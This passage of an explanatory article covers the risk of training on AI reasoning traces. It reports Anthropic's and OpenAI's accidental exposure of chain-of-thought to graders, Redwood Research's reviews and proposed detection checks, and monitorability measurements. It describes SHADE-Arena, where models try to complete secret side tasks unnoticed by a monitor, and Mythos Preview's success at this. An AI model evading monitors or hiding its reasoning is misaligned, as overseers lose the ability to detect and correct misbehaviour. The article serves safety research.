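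The last version matters because ordinary training can also change a model's representations. Afterwards, people would label new outputs from each model. The researchers would test the old probe on these labeled outputs and train a new probe on some of them.

| Old probe | New probe | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The tool survived this training |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | This probe wore out, but the information is still readable |
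| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Training made the property harder to read by any similar probe |

If the frozen-copy version did as well as the version without a probe, even after training had changed the model a lot, that would be strong evidence for Goodfire. If its probes became clearly less accurate, the critics would be right about this method too. The published experiments are too short and too different from one another to show which outcome is more likely.

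### What laboratories do with reasoning traces

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't train against reasoning traces or against monitors that read activations, with two exceptions. First, it trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, some of which it had filtered out using their reasoning traces. Second, a technical error gave reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which involved computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The company didn't know whether this had significantly affected the model's reasoning.

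Its August 2026 risk report gave figures for more models, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*:

| Model | Training episodes with exposed traces |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The August figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's, possibly because it counts only episodes used in training. Mowshowitz describes all the figures as lower bounds. Several times, the company thought it had removed almost every source of exposure, then found more.

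According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes the exposure substantially reduced how well people can monitor Mythos Preview through its traces, but it saw no sign that the traces had become less faithful. The evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of runs with long traces, up from about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview is far more capable than those models, so the comparison alone isn't enough to tell how much of the rise came from the error.

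OpenAI had a similar accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's account of it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for a reasoning trace). The review reports that graders with access to traces scored 1.5% of the training runs, or trajectories, for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

To check for damage, OpenAI looked for an effect of the traces on the graders' scores and found none that was easily measurable. It also tracked monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the trace, using a measure that Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had developed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The measure stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect.

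Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely, and its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these tests to detect. For example, a grader might react to only 0.1% of the traces it sees, which would be 15 of every million trajectories overall. Leading models train on so many trajectories that the total could still exceed the number in most published experiments on the subject.

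Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such mistakes, which shows how little outsiders can tell without disclosure. It also suggests two ways to find the error. Someone can read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives, or a program can alter the trace, leave everything else in the episode unchanged, and check whether the reward changes.

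Reading 100 examples would almost certainly catch an error that affects 8% of episodes. For an error that affects only 0.2% of episodes, reading 100 examples would have about an 82% chance of missing it ($0.998^{100}$), and a 95% chance of finding it would require reading about 1,500. The automatic test is therefore better for rare errors. Redwood Research guesses that a reasonably reliable process would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks to build.

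OpenAI now also reports monitorability over time. It has released its tests to other developers and added results to the published safety documents of several earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a core goal of OpenAI's research, but reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The decrease doesn't show that anyone graded Astra's traces. Redwood Research notes that models can inherit habits from earlier models' outputs, and that training on final outputs can also change the traces. It thinks these effects may well matter more than the small share of accidental grading.

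Some developers train directly on a model's reasoning trace. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, and any developer who uses step labels to reward a model's reasoning is also training on the trace. A developer who wants both good steps and an informative trace could have the model think first and then write a separate solution, and apply the step labels only to the solution. Training on outputs can still affect the thinking, so the developer would need to alter steps in both and see whether the answer changes.
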